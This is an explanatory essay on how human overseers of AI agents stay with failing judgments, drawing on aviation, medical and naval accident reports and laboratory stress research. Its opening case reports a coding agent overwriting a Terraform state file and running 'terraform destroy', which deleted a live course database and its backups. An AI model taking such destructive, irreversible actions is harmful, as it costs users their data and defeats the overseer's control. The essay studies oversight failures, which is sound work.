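# When human overseers lock onto a failing judgment about an AI agent

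## What it means to stay with a failing judgment about an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input between steps. An overseer is a person who watches, reviews, approves or can stop that work. Overseers have to judge whether the agent is doing what it should and update that judgment as the run goes on. Some form a judgment early and keep it after the evidence has turned against it. Research on pilots, anaesthetists and control-room crews describes the same failure, mostly under the names perseveration and attentional tunneling.

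On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that the first sign of trouble was a long list of resources Terraform was about to create. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had expected five or six, but the plan had a hundred. He stopped the run and asked why. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and had begun to create them all again.

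Up to this point, oversight was working. Grigorev then told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates it had just created. Meanwhile, he fetched the real state file from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, where it replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice. A little later, the agent wrote that it could not finish the deletions as planned and would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. "That looked logical," Grigorev writes, and he let it go ahead, still believing it would delete only duplicates. He discovered the mistake when the course site went down. The command had deleted two and a half years of student submissions along with the automatic backups, and Amazon needed 24 hours to restore a copy.

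Grigorev caught the small setup mistake on the new laptop that Fortune (2026) blamed for the loss, but he missed a later change. By then he believed the agent was clearing up duplicates, and everything that followed could fit that belief. Two pieces of evidence counted against it. He never took in the unpacking, and he read the message about the destroy command but took it as routine. It would be unfair to make much of his response to the message, because destroying everything in the state file would have been a sensible way to clean up if the file had still listed only the duplicates.

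### The overseer's job

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. People overseeing an agent approve steps before they happen, read the trace (the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasoning), check the finished work and, if necessary, stop the run. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied these activities in Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser. Its users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any point, and they must approve any irreversible action. The trace appears as running text beside screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

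*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains, in which 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) observes that researchers regard reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system, although the controlled studies in the field mostly use artificial checking tasks.

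The conditions for careful review are poor. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the overseer is often also the user, who has their own goal to reach. The agent also generates material faster than anyone can meaningfully read it. Participants in the Magentic-UI study found the trace wordy and repetitive, and one said that after missing the moment when something happened, "it's hard for me to go back".

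### Evidence unheeded and evidence unseen

Perseveration began as a clinical term for continuing or repeating an action after the reason for it has gone. In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues (2019) single out the form that Sandson and Albert called stuck-in-set, "the inappropriate maintenance of a current category or framework". Clinicians commonly test for it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which patients sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, that later changes without notice. A patient who is stuck in set keeps sorting by colour. Dehais and colleagues argue that healthy people do something similar at work when stress or overload briefly impairs the brain's control functions. For an overseer, perseveration means keeping to a judgment or course of action after evidence shows that it no longer fits.

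The concept of attentional tunneling comes from aviation. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, treats it as one reason people handling several tasks lose control of them. They keep their attention on one information source, hypothesis or goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting others. Wickens reviewed evidence linking it to certain cockpit displays, fault handling, and complacency caused by reliable automation. An overseer who spends ten minutes on one failing test while the agent edits other files is tunneling if those files matter, but may be using the time well if they don't.

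An overseer who perseverates, in the plain sense, sees the contrary evidence but keeps the same judgment, while one who tunnels never takes the evidence in. The two overlap slightly, since Wickens counts a hypothesis among the things attention can become fixed on, and Dehais and colleagues regard failures to notice as one route into perseveration. But the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, makes much the same distinction in its framework for analysing operators' errors, which puts "detecting and noticing" and "understanding and sensemaking" under separate headings and lists separate causes of failure for each.

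People who review agents sometimes disregard evidence they have seen and sometimes miss it altogether. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants use the agent to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. One participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and used its own estimate. Three of those six participants did not notice, although the evidence was in the trace.

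The evidence that a tunnelling pilot misses is usually already there in the cockpit, but an overseer reviewing an agent's work sometimes has to produce the evidence first. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes left a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks. In 35 of the 71 attempts at such tasks, the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, for instance by running the code on a well-chosen input, but in five of those 35 the participant missed what it meant. In the other 36 attempts no such evidence came up, and nearly all of those defects survived.

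Strictly, none of this shows that anyone locked onto a judgment. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, a study of error in medicine, Cook and Woods (1994) set two conditions for what they call fixation. The person or team must persist in the judgment over time, and there must have been cues that could have led them to revise it if someone had observed and interpreted them properly. A single oversight or plain ignorance does not qualify. Participants who missed a silent defect spent under six minutes on the task on average, which left little time to persist in a judgment. Grigorev's case comes closer, because the mistaken belief lasted through at least two chances to correct it.

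### Neighbouring errors

Staying with a failing judgment resembles several better-known biases. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first estimate or opinion one encounters, whether one's own or a machine's. An anchored overseer revises their judgment when evidence arrives, but not enough. Experiments on AI advice measure the size of such revisions as "weight of advice". Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, an overseer who thinks the code is sound runs the tests it is likely to pass.

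In automation bias, a person accepts a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, even when the output is wrong. This can happen to someone who never formed a judgment to persist in. Loss of vigilance is another separate problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users aren't absorbed in anything in particular, whereas a tunneling overseer may be working very hard on the wrong thing.

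Any of these can contribute to perseveration. An overseer may form a first opinion from the agent's closing summary, then protect it through a one-sided search for evidence. But perseveration happens over time, so to show it a researcher needs to measure the same person's judgment at least twice, once before the contrary evidence and once after. An experiment that records a single verdict on a finished piece of work can show that people miss errors, but not that they kept to a judgment despite contrary evidence.

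### Fine, broken, or broken in some other way

The failing judgment is often that the agent is fine, but it can be a different one. *Behind Human Error* (Woods et al., 1994) reports three patterns that De Keyser and Woods had observed in fixated operators. In one, which they called "everything is O.K.", operators discount signs of trouble or explain them away. An overseer who reads a run of odd log entries as noise fits this pattern.

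In "this and nothing else", the operators hold to one strategy or goal. They repeat the same action or recheck the same data, and they often see that it achieves nothing. An overseer might decide that a badly worded prompt is causing the agent's failures and rewrite it six times, while the real cause, an expired password, is given in the error message. The remaining pattern, "everything but that", hardly looks like being stuck, because the operators keep changing their explanation. They never reach the correct one. An overseer might blame the model, then the network, then the tests, when the agent has been working from an old copy of the data.

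An overseer can also stay too long with the judgment that the agent is broken, and keep restarting or overriding an agent that has recovered from an early mistake. There is less evidence about this case. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising a trace, reviewers accepted every correct answer with one design but only 83% and 92% of them with the other two, so people sometimes reject correct work. The study did not test whether they hold to such a verdict against later evidence.

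### Being caught and taking a chance

Dehais and colleagues separate involuntary persistence, where the operator is stuck in the wrong strategy without realising it, from persistence as conscious risk-taking. The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use described something like both, though they were talking about skipping checks, not sticking to a judgment. One knew they were doing it and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

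Grigorev did both in one evening. The agent had recommended keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from that of the course platform. He gambled by overruling it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, knowing roughly what the trade-off was. He wasn't gambling when he let the destroy command run, because he had no idea that the course platform was at risk. The distinction matters for remedies because Dehais and colleagues expect an interface that redirects attention to help an operator who is caught, but expect a confident operator who has chosen to press on to ignore it.

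### When is it a mistake to persist?

Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that an agent is fine. Anomalies occasionally appear in the trace, each independent of the others and three times as likely if the agent is failing as if it is fine. Pausing the agent carries a loss of 1, letting a failing agent run carries a loss of 5, and letting a healthy one run carries no loss. If *p* is the probability that the agent is failing, the expected loss from letting it run is 5*p*, so pausing is better when 5*p* > 1, or *p* > 20%.

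Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, which here are the chance that the agent is failing divided by the chance that it is fine. The odds start at 10 to 90, or 1/9. Each anomaly multiplies them by 3, so one anomaly brings them to 1/3, a probability of 25%. Another overseer might start from the same odds but treat each anomaly as only 1.2 times as likely if the agent is failing as if it is fine.

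| Anomalies so far | Chance of failure, multiplying by 3 | Chance of failure, multiplying by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 16% |
| 4 | 90% | 19% |
| 5 | 96% | 22% |

Before the first anomaly, both overseers are right to let the agent run. After it, the first overseer should pause, though only just, since carrying on has an expected loss of 1.25, against 1 for pausing. The second overseer's doubt grows with every anomaly, and they could honestly say that they have taken each one into account. Yet after four anomalies their doubt is only about 19%, when it should be 90%, and they are still letting the agent run at an expected loss of 4.5. They pause at the fifth.

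A second overseer would weigh anomalies correctly but is absorbed in another part of the trace and misses all four, so their estimate stays at 10%. A third sees all four and correctly puts the chance of failure at 90%, but carries on because a deadline raises their loss from pausing above 4.5. The log shows four anomalies and no pause in all three cases, so readers can't tell from it whether the overseer disregarded the evidence, missed it, or knowingly took the risk.

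With other numbers, the overseer is right to stay with the original judgment. Someone with good grounds for being 98% sure at the start that the agent is working should let two anomalies pass, which bring the chance of failure to only 16%, and pause at the third. If the loss from pausing is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 40% and the first anomaly no longer justifies a pause. Four error messages from one dropped connection should count as roughly one anomaly because they are not independent. The example also leaves out the steps without anomalies, which are evidence that the agent is working. If a failing agent produces an anomaly in 30% of its steps and a working one in 10%, each clean step multiplies the odds of failure by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Four anomalies spread over twenty steps then leave the chance of failure at about 14%, which is low enough that the overseer is right to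 let the agent run.

The literature on fixation also recognizes that a wrong first judgment, and some persistence in it, can be reasonable. According to *Behind Human Error*, the first assessment usually fits the partial information available at the time. Some discrepant signals are false alarms, which a good diagnostician ought to discount. In "garden-path" problems, strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker, later ones point to the right one. Cook and Woods insist that going down such a path is not in itself an error, and that the problem begins when the practitioner fails to revise the assessment. They add that a practitioner whose attention jumps to every new signal may never form a coherent picture.

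The example assumes that a given oddity is 3 times as likely when the agent is failing as when it is healthy. In real work, nobody gives the overseer that figure, and anyone who investigates afterwards already knows the outcome. Cook and Woods warn about this hindsight in judging which cue "should" have alerted someone. A hundred new resources where one expected five or six is a strong signal by any estimate, and Grigorev acted on it. An archive unpacked into a working folder means a good deal to someone already worried about the state file, but very little to anyone else.

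## Accident and incident investigations

A log that records four anomalies and no pause doesn't show what the overseer was thinking. Accident investigators usually have more evidence, such as recordings of what people said, interviews with survivors, and timestamps that match both to instrument readings. Researchers who study perseveration rely on the investigators' reports. Dehais and colleagues, for example, cite an airliner that ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978 and a patient who died after a failed anaesthetic in 2005. The official records of both cases are more complicated than the short versions.

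### Fuel running low over Portland

United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland on the evening of 28 December 1978, with 189 people on board. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt a jolt and got a green light for the nose gear but none for the main gear. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the official US investigation, the gear was down, but corrosion had let the right main gear drop too fast, which disabled the switch behind its cockpit light. The flight engineer checked the indicators on the wings, which also indicated that the gear was down. About 30 minutes before the crash, the airline's maintenance staff confirmed by radio that the crew had done all they could. The investigators thought the captain could have tried to land then, but he kept circling so that the cabin crew could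 prepare the passengers for a rough landing.

The crew discussed fuel repeatedly. AVweb's *Close-Up* reprints the report with its clock times. The third column of the table is each fuel figure divided by 220 pounds a minute, the investigators' estimate of consumption.

| Time | Fuel mentioned | Minutes left | What the captain did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:41 | 7,000 lb | 32 | Told the airline he would hold for another 15 or 20 minutes |
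| 17:49 | 5,000 lb | 23 | Called the blinking fuel-pump lights "about right"; talk returned to the gear |
| 17:57 | 4,000 lb | 18 | Sent the flight engineer to see how the cabin was getting on |
| 18:02 | 3,000 lb | 14 | Explained what to do if the gear folded on touchdown |

Nobody on the recording did that division. At 17:50 the captain asked for a landing weight that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air, with three or four thousand pounds of fuel left at the end. Fifteen minutes of flying would have burned 3,300 of the remaining 5,000 pounds. The flight engineer objected that this would "really run us low on fuel here", but then supplied a figure based on 3,000 pounds. At 18:01 the crew accepted a turn away from the airport. Five minutes later, just as the captain decided to land, an engine failed. He asked "Why?" twice before the first officer answered, "Fuel." At 18:10 the captain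 was still partly preoccupied with the landing gear, and had the engineer reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on. The aircraft crashed at about 18:15, and ten people died.

On the voice recording, the crew asked for or reported the fuel quantity at least five times between 17:46 and 18:03, and the captain gave the figure himself twice. This contradicts Dehais and colleagues' statement that the pilots "forgot to check the fuel tank instrument". This is mainly a case of evidence unheeded, since the crew knew the fuel quantity but didn't work out how many minutes of flight it left them. They may also have been tunneling. The NTSB thought that their instrument scan had "probably narrowed", but a voice recording can't show where they looked.

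The investigators also considered whether the captain had stayed in the air on purpose to burn off fuel and reduce the risk of fire on landing. They found no evidence of this and reasoned that he would have told the first officer and flight engineer. They were less sure about those two, concluding that the pair had either not grasped how serious the fuel state was or not managed to get it across. If the two saw the problem but couldn't persuade the captain, they had not locked onto a failing judgment themselves.

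### A stall warning that nobody mentioned

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic with 228 people on board when its airspeed readings failed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The captain was on a rest break. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the copilot who took the controls raised the nose. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes the next four minutes almost second by second.

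The stall warning first sounded twice, briefly. A stall means that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot correctly said that they had lost the speed readings. He noticed that they were climbing and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and slowing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall". The pilot flying set full thrust and kept raising the nose. Neither copilot ever mentioned the warning, nor did the captain, who came back just as it stopped. The aircraft was still stalled when it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

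The investigators could not determine whether the crew heard the stall warning. A different alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and the investigators did not rule out that the crew never identified the warning in the noise. Psychologists use the term inattentional deafness for failing to notice a clearly audible sound because one's attention is elsewhere, and researchers have since produced it in pilots in simulators. But the pilot flying may well have heard the warning, because he applied full thrust, which was part of the response the pilots had learned for an approaching stall. He also said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust back and tried to extend the speedbrakes. These actions fit a belief that the plane was flying too fast, in which case a stall warning would have seemed false to him.

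The record therefore doesn't establish whether the crew failed to notice the evidence or noticed it and didn't act on it, and it contains no sign of a deliberate gamble. Some of the evidence was also misleading. When the measured speeds fell too low, the system treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, although the stall was getting worse. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped. The guidance bars on his display had also at times indicated a nose-up attitude. A pilot who trusted his instruments completely could have wrongly concluded that pulling up was correct.

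### Twenty minutes without an airway

On 29 March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a private clinic for planned sinus surgery. Once she was under anaesthetic, the doctors could not fit a mask in her throat, could hardly get air into her lungs and could not see the larynx to pass a breathing tube. Her blood oxygen saturation fell to 40%. Anaesthetists' guidelines for this emergency put oxygen first, if necessary through an opening cut in the windpipe. *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005) found that two consultant anaesthetists and a consultant surgeon kept trying to place the tube while her saturation stayed at or below 40% for about 20 minutes. She died on 11 April.

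Theatre staff had a tracheostomy set, the equipment for opening the windpipe, ready in the room, and told the review they were surprised nobody used it. The patient's husband, Martin Bromiley, later compiled a fuller timeline from the review and the inquest evidence. According to his timeline, one nurse announced that the set was available, but the consultants ignored her. Another nurse booked an intensive care bed, then cancelled it after seeing how the consultants reacted.

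Harmer wrote that the clinicians "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time", which suggests that they lost track of one crucial piece of evidence, the elapsed time, while working on another. The nurse's announcement is harder to classify. The three people struggling with the airway may not have taken in what she said, or they may have heard it and gambled that the next attempt would work. Harmer could not interview the surgeon, and there was no recording. The second explanation is possible, but nothing in the review supports it.

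Accounts give different durations for the episode. Dehais and colleagues report that the team persisted for 35 minutes before giving up, while Harmer's figure of 20 minutes is the time the patient spent at very low oxygen saturation. The figures need not conflict, since only the first measures time spent on the failing plan. Harmer also cautioned that nobody can know whether an earlier change of plan would have saved the patient.

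### An airliner labelled as a fighter

Of these cases, the one most like reviewing a machine's account of events is from 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The officers never saw the aircraft. They worked in a control room from radar tracks, transponder codes and one another's reports, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five to decide whether to fire.

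In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) traced how a ship's crew came to label the airliner an F-14 fighter. Shortly after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up a military transponder code and announced an Iranian F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The equipment was still set to the area around the airfield, which military and civilian aircraft shared, and may have picked up another aircraft's signal. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

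According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence looked for contrary evidence by having a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor reported no matching flight. The room was dark, the sailor had to allow for a time-zone difference, and Flight 655 had left late. The ship's radio challenges also went unanswered, so an innocent explanation seemed less likely after the checks than before.

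The last and strangest error concerned the aircraft's altitude. Rogers received correct readings until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The officer tracking it then reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Three others in the room came to believe the same, though perhaps not independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The ship's system had recorded the climb accurately, and the investigation could not explain the misreading.

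Rogers never saw the decisive evidence, because his team told him the opposite of what the radar showed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, likewise said in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that the captain "never received the clear evidence" that the aircraft was not part of the battle. The officer who suggested a commercial flight went unheeded, but with so little time it is hard to say that anyone held to the label against good evidence for long. The decision was also something of a knowing risk, since Rogers had to weigh shooting down a harmless aircraft against losing his ship. Crowe's endorsement of the Fogarty report defends the decision on those grounds, and adds that the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" even if nobody had called it an F-14. Crowe was judging his own service's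 conduct, which is a reason for some caution. But his point about the default label is fair, because a team that starts from "hostile" needs evidence to change that judgment.

Stress is the usual explanation of the case, but it is weakly supported. In *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, Yates, Klatzky and Young describe the claim that stress impaired the crew as a conjecture by Wickens. The crew were certainly under pressure, but the investigation could not test whether they would have read the altitude correctly without it.

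### An agent incident with no voice recorder

Grigorev's account of the deleted course platform is a similar timeline and includes the overseer's reading of the early signs. But he wrote it after he knew the outcome, and no investigator compared it with a record made at the time. An agent's trace, like a flight data recorder, records what the machine did, but it captures the overseer's thinking only where the overseer typed something. Much of what investigators know about Flight 173 comes from what the pilots said to each other, whereas someone working alone with a coding agent can approve a step without recording how they interpreted it. A one-line note of what the person expected to happen at each approval would give a later investigator more evidence than the click alone. Without such a record, an incident report can establish that oversight failed but not that anyone locked onto a judgment.

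### Reading the outcome back

Hindsight, which Cook and Woods warn about, also colours official reports. The crew in the Portland accident would probably have reached the airport if they had turned back at 18:02. By the NTSB's own figures, the aircraft was then about five nautical miles away with some 14 minutes of fuel, and a few minutes later, from much farther out, the captain expected to land in about five minutes. Yet the NTSB wrote that the accident "became inevitable" around the time of the turn away from the airport at 18:01. After going through the tapes from the Vincennes, Frank Carlucci, the US defence secretary, similarly spoke of a "sense of inexorability" that the airliner would be shot down, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody in the control room could have felt that an airliner was bound to be shot down, because they did not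 know the aircraft was an airliner.

A judgment made afterwards can be fair if the people involved could have reached the same conclusion with what they had at the time. The same Portland report calls the fuel exhaustion predictable. The fuel figures were strong evidence, because the crew could have predicted it in their heads by dividing numbers they had just said aloud. The stall warning on Flight 447 was weaker evidence than it looks in a transcript, where the reader doesn't hear the other alert sounding over it.

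Early accounts can err in the opposite direction, by repeating the mistaken beliefs of the people involved. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation found the plane was climbing and inside the corridor. Readers of the first account would have concluded that the crew had judged the evidence well.

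Investigators' research interests can also affect what they find. Yates and colleagues discuss Helmreich's study of a 1989 airliner crash on take-off at Dryden, Ontario, which concluded that time pressure and other stressors quite likely led the pilots into faulty decisions. They point out that Helmreich already knew the research on stress and so would have been looking for its effects, while other investigators might not have. They recommend that every inquiry critically assess the role of stress. Doing the same for fixation would help, provided investigators also ask what would count against it, because it is very easy to call someone "fixated" when a long delay was followed by a disaster.

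### The flights that landed

Selection bias is a more serious problem with accident files. Investigators study cases that ended badly, so a reader sees the crews that persisted and crashed but hardly any that persisted and avoided an accident, whether through luck or because they were right.

The BEA partly filled this gap by examining 13 other Airbus flights that had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The records showed no crew applying the set procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. Some crews responded by descending. Across a wider set of 17 events, however, many crews said the warning had surprised them and tended to regard it as inconsistent with everything else. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits. In most of those flights, brief turbulence caused the warning and no drastic response was needed.

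Comparable crews often doubted the stall warning, usually without harm. Flight 447 differed because the pilot kept raising the nose, which turned a brief false alarm into a real stall. Someone who had read only the accident file might have blamed the crash on the pilots' disbelief. After comparing the cases, the investigators concluded that other crews could be expected to ignore the first brief warnings too, so their recommendations cover training and cockpit design as well as the pilots' actions.

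Medical inquiries also leave out the mistakes that staff correct in time. RNZ (2025) reported on a New Zealand woman who died after a breathing tube went into her food pipe and the team did not recognise it. They had an "overwhelming expectation of bronchospasm", a tightening of the airways that also makes it hard to ventilate a patient. They had grounds for this expectation. The Health and Disability Commissioner's published decision includes notes from her earlier care that record suspected bronchospasm and preventive treatment for it. The doctor in charge said he had dealt with several misplaced tubes over the years, all of which staff had quickly found and corrected. Those cases would not have led to an inquiry like this one, but estimating how often staff abandon a strong first diagnosis in time would require counting them too.

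Airlines generally require crews to break off a landing and go around if the approach is unstabilised, meaning that close to the ground the aircraft is still too fast, too high or otherwise not set up to land. According to Blajev and Curtis's (2017) report for the Flight Safety Foundation, only about 3% of crews do so. The rest continue, and the great majority of them land without an accident.

Suppose an investigator collects a hundred landing accidents that followed unstabilised approaches and finds that the crew continued in every one. This is inevitable, because a crew that goes around does not land from that approach. Crews continue 97% of all unstabilised approaches. By Bayes's rule, learning that a crew continued therefore multiplies the probability of a landing accident by only 100/97, or about 1.03. This does not show that continuing is safe. Judging its safety would require comparing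 the accident rate for continued approaches with the rate for go-arounds, which carry risks of their own. Accident files record the accidents but not the total number of continued approaches or go-arounds, so they cannot provide either rate.

The 97% also does not measure perseveration. Some of those crews will not have noticed that the approach was unstable. Others will have known the rule and judged, perhaps correctly, that they could stabilize the aircraft before touchdown, and a few may have been perseverating.

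Yates and colleagues suggest archives of voluntary reports, such as NASA's collection of anonymous reports from people in US civil aviation, as a cheaper and larger source than full investigations. These reports outnumber crashes, but people report only events they consider hazardous, so someone who never noticed a warning will not report it. Records that accumulate whatever the outcome are better for this purpose, and agents already produce them, since an ordinary run leaves the same sort of trace as a disastrous one. An organisation that kept these traces together with its overseers' approvals could count how often someone approved a step after an odd sign and no harm followed, a number that every case in this literature lacks.

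## Laboratory studies of stress, time pressure and changing one's mind

Accident files leave out most of the crews that persisted with a failing plan and came to no harm. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning volunteers to a stressed or an unstressed group and counting how often each group sticks with an approach that has stopped working. However, the stress is mild, and the task is often as simple as sorting cards.

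Psychologists have offered three main explanations for why people under pressure fail to revise a judgment. Stress may narrow what they notice, it may weaken the brain systems that let them change course, or a shortage of time may make them want the question settled. In other experiments, people lock onto a judgment without any stress or hurry, so pressure is not always the cause.

### Counting perseverative errors

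Researchers also use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the clinical test with the hidden rule, to measure perseveration in healthy volunteers. Knauft, Waldron and colleagues used a computer version with three possible rules in *Perceived chronic stress influences the effect of acute stress on cognitive flexibility* (2021). The program reports after every card whether the participant sorted it correctly, and switches to another rule after six correct cards. A perseverative error is a card sorted by the old rule after the program has reported that this rule is wrong.

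This fits the definition of perseveration closely. The volunteer demonstrably held a judgment before the contrary evidence came, and that evidence is plain and immediate. The test reveals little about attentional tunneling, because there is hardly anything else on the screen to neglect. It is also much easier than most oversight. Knauft and colleagues' students averaged only about four perseverative errors per test, and sorting six cards correctly gives people little reason to become attached to a rule. The test does have some connection with work outside the laboratory, since Dehais and colleagues cite a correlation between pilots' errors on it and their decisions to continue a simulated landing in bad weather.

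### How much acute stress matters

Researchers mostly stress volunteers in one of two ways. In the Trier Social Stress Test, the volunteer goes through a mock job interview and does mental arithmetic in front of a panel trained to show no reaction. In the cold pressor test, the volunteer holds a hand in ice water for a few minutes.

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, found only six experiments, with 280 people in all, in which a stressor like these preceded a test of cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking. Stress made people less flexible, with an average effect of *g* = −0.30, where *g* is the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen unstressed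 one about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if stress made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to −0.02, or from about 66 times in 100 down to 51.

That is a small effect, and the estimate is rough. Shields and colleagues calculate that a single experiment would need 330 people, more than all six experiments had combined, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An experiment of average size, with 47 people in two groups, would detect it about one time in six. The effect looked larger in experiments with harsher stressors and in those where researchers had screened out complications such as medication and smoking. But six experiments are too few to establish this, and Shields and colleagues warn that these comparisons have about twice the usual risk of a false positive.

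Newer experiments have not settled the matter. Knauft and colleagues had 95 students take the card-sorting test, hold a hand in either ice water or warm water, and take the test again. Average errors fell from 4.00 to 3.36 in the ice-water group and from 4.39 to 3.45 in the warm-water group, presumably through practice, and the ice water made no overall difference. The difference between the groups did depend on how stressed people had felt over the past month, but this pattern appeared in the two tests combined. Because one of those tests came before the ice water, the pattern is weak evidence about the ice water's effect. A second experiment, with 33 women, also found no significant difference in errors between the stressed and unstressed groups.

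It is also unclear who is affected. *Acute stress impairs cognitive flexibility in men, not women* (Shields, Trainor and colleagues, 2016) reports a sex difference that Knauft and colleagues did not find. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports that switching between two kinds of eye movement impaired people's performance less when they were under stress. Shields and Yonelinas (2018), replying to critics of the pooled analysis, agreed that researchers should ideally analyse each stressor and each task separately. There are too few card-sorting experiments to do that yet.

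Acute stress probably makes people slightly slower to drop a failing rule. An effect as small as the one measured in the laboratory could not explain why three consultants spent twenty minutes on a failing procedure, but a dying patient is very likely far more stressful than ice water, so the effect on them may have been larger. Researchers could not ethically reproduce that level of stress in an experiment.

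### Narrowed attention

In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. People drop irrelevant cues first, so mild arousal can improve their performance. As arousal rises further, they start to drop cues they need for the task. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, calls this "the tunnel hypothesis" and lists studies that support it. The hypothesis would explain how someone under stress can do the main task well but miss what is happening around it.

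Shields and colleagues pooled experiments on ignoring irrelevant information and found that stress made people worse at it, with an effect of −0.21. They concluded that stressed people react more to whatever is most striking. This is close to a test of Easterbrook's theory, which predicts that moderately stressed people ignore distractions better than calm ones. If Shields and colleagues are right, a stressed overseer would react to every red error message. On Easterbrook's theory, the overseer would stay with one part of the screen.

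A defender of Easterbrook could reply that these volunteers were already aroused enough to miss useful cues, or that a distraction in the middle of the task is the last kind of cue people stop noticing. Either might be true, but both replies show how flexible the hypothesis is. Unless researchers state beforehand which cues are central, they can call whatever people missed peripheral. Once the crew of Flight 173 had finished the gear checks, fuel was about as central as a cue could be, and they kept reading out how much was left.

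### Stress chemistry and habit

*Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* (Arnsten, 2009) describes how stress disrupts the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that lets people hold information in mind, suppress unsuitable responses and notice their own errors. Under psychological stress, the amygdala, a structure central to fear, triggers the release of large amounts of noradrenaline and dopamine. The prefrontal cortex needs some of both. At moderate levels, noradrenaline binds to one type of receptor and strengthens the firing of the neurons that keep information in mind. At high levels, it also binds to less sensitive receptors, which suppress that firing. Dopamine follows a similar pattern, so performance plotted against either chemical forms an inverted U. As prefrontal control weakens, faster emotional reactions and habits take over.

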